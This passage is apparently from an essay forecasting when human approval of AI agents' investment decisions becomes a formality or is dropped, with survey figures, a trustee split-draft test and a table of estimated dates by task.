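The calculation is some evidence of how soon an agent might carry out a whole research project, but much weaker evidence of whether the agent would invest well. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with answers that researchers can check, and, unlike in investing, the right answer doesn't change because someone else acted on it first. A success rate of one half would also be far too low for a system that trades without approval.

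Task length is also different from the decision horizon. An agent might complete a year's worth of research on the pension fund's allocation in an afternoon, but the trustees would still need many years of returns to judge its recommendation. Faster progress can make judging the agent's advice harder, because the supplier will replace the model more often.

Language models have mostly traded badly in public contests, and nobody yet knows whether stronger versions will do better, according to Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*. Jay Azhang, who ran one of the contests, said the models don't correctly weigh the many things that move share prices. More capable models might learn to do this, but the right answers keep changing because a pattern tends to lose its value once enough investors trade on it.

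### Approval that changes nothing

A firm can keep a person in the loop long after she has stopped affecting its decisions. Her approval is a formality unless the results would be different without it. She might change the results by refusing a bad purchase or changing its size, or the developers might be more careful because they expect her review.

In KPMG's survey for the first quarter of 2026, 77 percent of leaders described their approach to managing agents over the next six to twelve months as "human-in-the-loop", in which a person validates outputs but doesn't oversee each action or decision. This can be effective when a reviewer can check the output, such as a list of forty companies, but is less so when the important choices came earlier, such as the rejection of 1,940 others.

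KPMG's survey the next quarter found that 59 percent of respondents held the chief executive or the executive committee accountable for decisions that AI informed or carried out. These executives can set limits and budgets, but they can't examine 400 proposals a day. They may contribute very effectively to the system's design but have almost no involvement in any particular trade.

Planted errors can show whether people reviewing share purchases are still effective. Trustees make too few allocation decisions for that method, but they could occasionally run a different test. The manager has the agent write two defensible drafts from the same evidence, one recommending 55 percent in shares and the other 65 percent. Half the trustees see the first draft and half see the second, and they vote separately before discussing them. If each group approves the draft it received, the agent is largely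 deciding the allocation, even if the minutes record it as the trustees' decision.

The trustees would need to know beforehand that such exercises take place. One result with seven people proves little, but their discussion afterwards might be more useful, since they would have to explain why they reached different conclusions from the same evidence.

Trustees also need an alternative to the agent's draft. If the manager has let go of everyone who could prepare an allocation without the agent, the trustees can refuse its proposal but can't easily replace it, so they will tend to approve it even if they have doubts. Paying two people to produce an independent allocation every few years would keep refusal practical.

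Human approval that has become a formality still has some value, because the person keeps the legal power to refuse and might use it in an emergency. But it can mislead clients into thinking that someone has examined the decision.

### Estimates by task

The estimates below give two dates for each task: when approval becomes mostly a formality, and when firms stop requiring it. Each estimate is for the year in which more than half of large managers, or of the pension funds that employ them, will have reached that point. The estimates are judgements based on the evidence above, not the output of a statistical model.

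In the fast case, the four-month doubling continues until about 2030, and agents become more reliable at investment work at a similar pace. In the slow case, agents keep improving but still make frequent errors well into the 2030s, and people have to catch them.

| Task | Mostly a formality: fast | Mostly a formality: slow | Approval not required: fast | Approval not required: slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
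| Execution, heavily traded shares | Already | Already | Already | Already |
| Execution, very large or unusual trades | 2030 | 2038 | 2031 | 2040 |
| Position sizing within written limits | 2029 | 2035 | 2031 | 2040 |
| Strategy selection | 2031 | 2042 | 2036 | After 2045 |
| Strategic asset allocation | 2033 | After 2045 | After 2045 | After 2045 |
| Setting objectives | After 2045 | After 2045 | After 2045 | After 2045 |
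| Accepting responsibility to clients | After 2045 | After 2045 | After 2045 | After 2045 |

The dates before 2035 could easily be wrong by five years, and the later ones by more. Software measures have so far been closer to the fast case, but financial firms have often been slow to adopt technology that already worked. According to figures cited by Republic World, algorithms' share of turnover in ordinary share trading on India's National Stock Exchange rose from 17 percent in the 2011 financial year to 50 percent in 2025. That took fourteen years, even though firms can measure trading results every day. Agents might spread faster because they can use the computers and order systems that firms already have.

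Among the tasks where people still approve decisions, position sizing has the earliest estimated dates because the decisions are frequent and small, and a separate program can enforce the limits. Very large trades have later dates in the slow case because they depend partly on relationships and because thinly traded securities provide less data.

The gap between the two dates is wider for strategy selection. Agents may soon compare strategies so thoroughly that a committee rarely disagrees with them, but clients will probably want a person to sign off until AI-run strategies have track records that clients trust. Trustees have almost no financial reason to give up their vote on strategic asset allocation. In the fast case, they could keep that vote past 2045 but lose most of their influence in the early 2030s, unless they maintain the staff and habits needed to disagree with the agents.

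Private savers may accept automated decisions sooner. Many already own target-date funds, which shift money from shares to bonds by a fixed formula as the saver approaches retirement, without the saver approving each change. Letting an agent adjust the formula to each person's circumstances would be a smaller step for them than for a pension fund's trustees.

Agents will probably write most routine letters to clients within a few years. They can also draft investment objectives and show what those objectives imply, but they can't settle how much risk a pension fund's members should bear for a chance of a better pension. If the fund loses $4.5 million, the trustees will still need a firm that can compensate it and a person they can require to explain the loss.

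If a large manager offered lower fees to clients who gave up approval, and many accepted, the estimated dates for position sizing should move several years earlier. A big loss at a fund run by an agent would move them later, and firms that had already removed approval might restore it.
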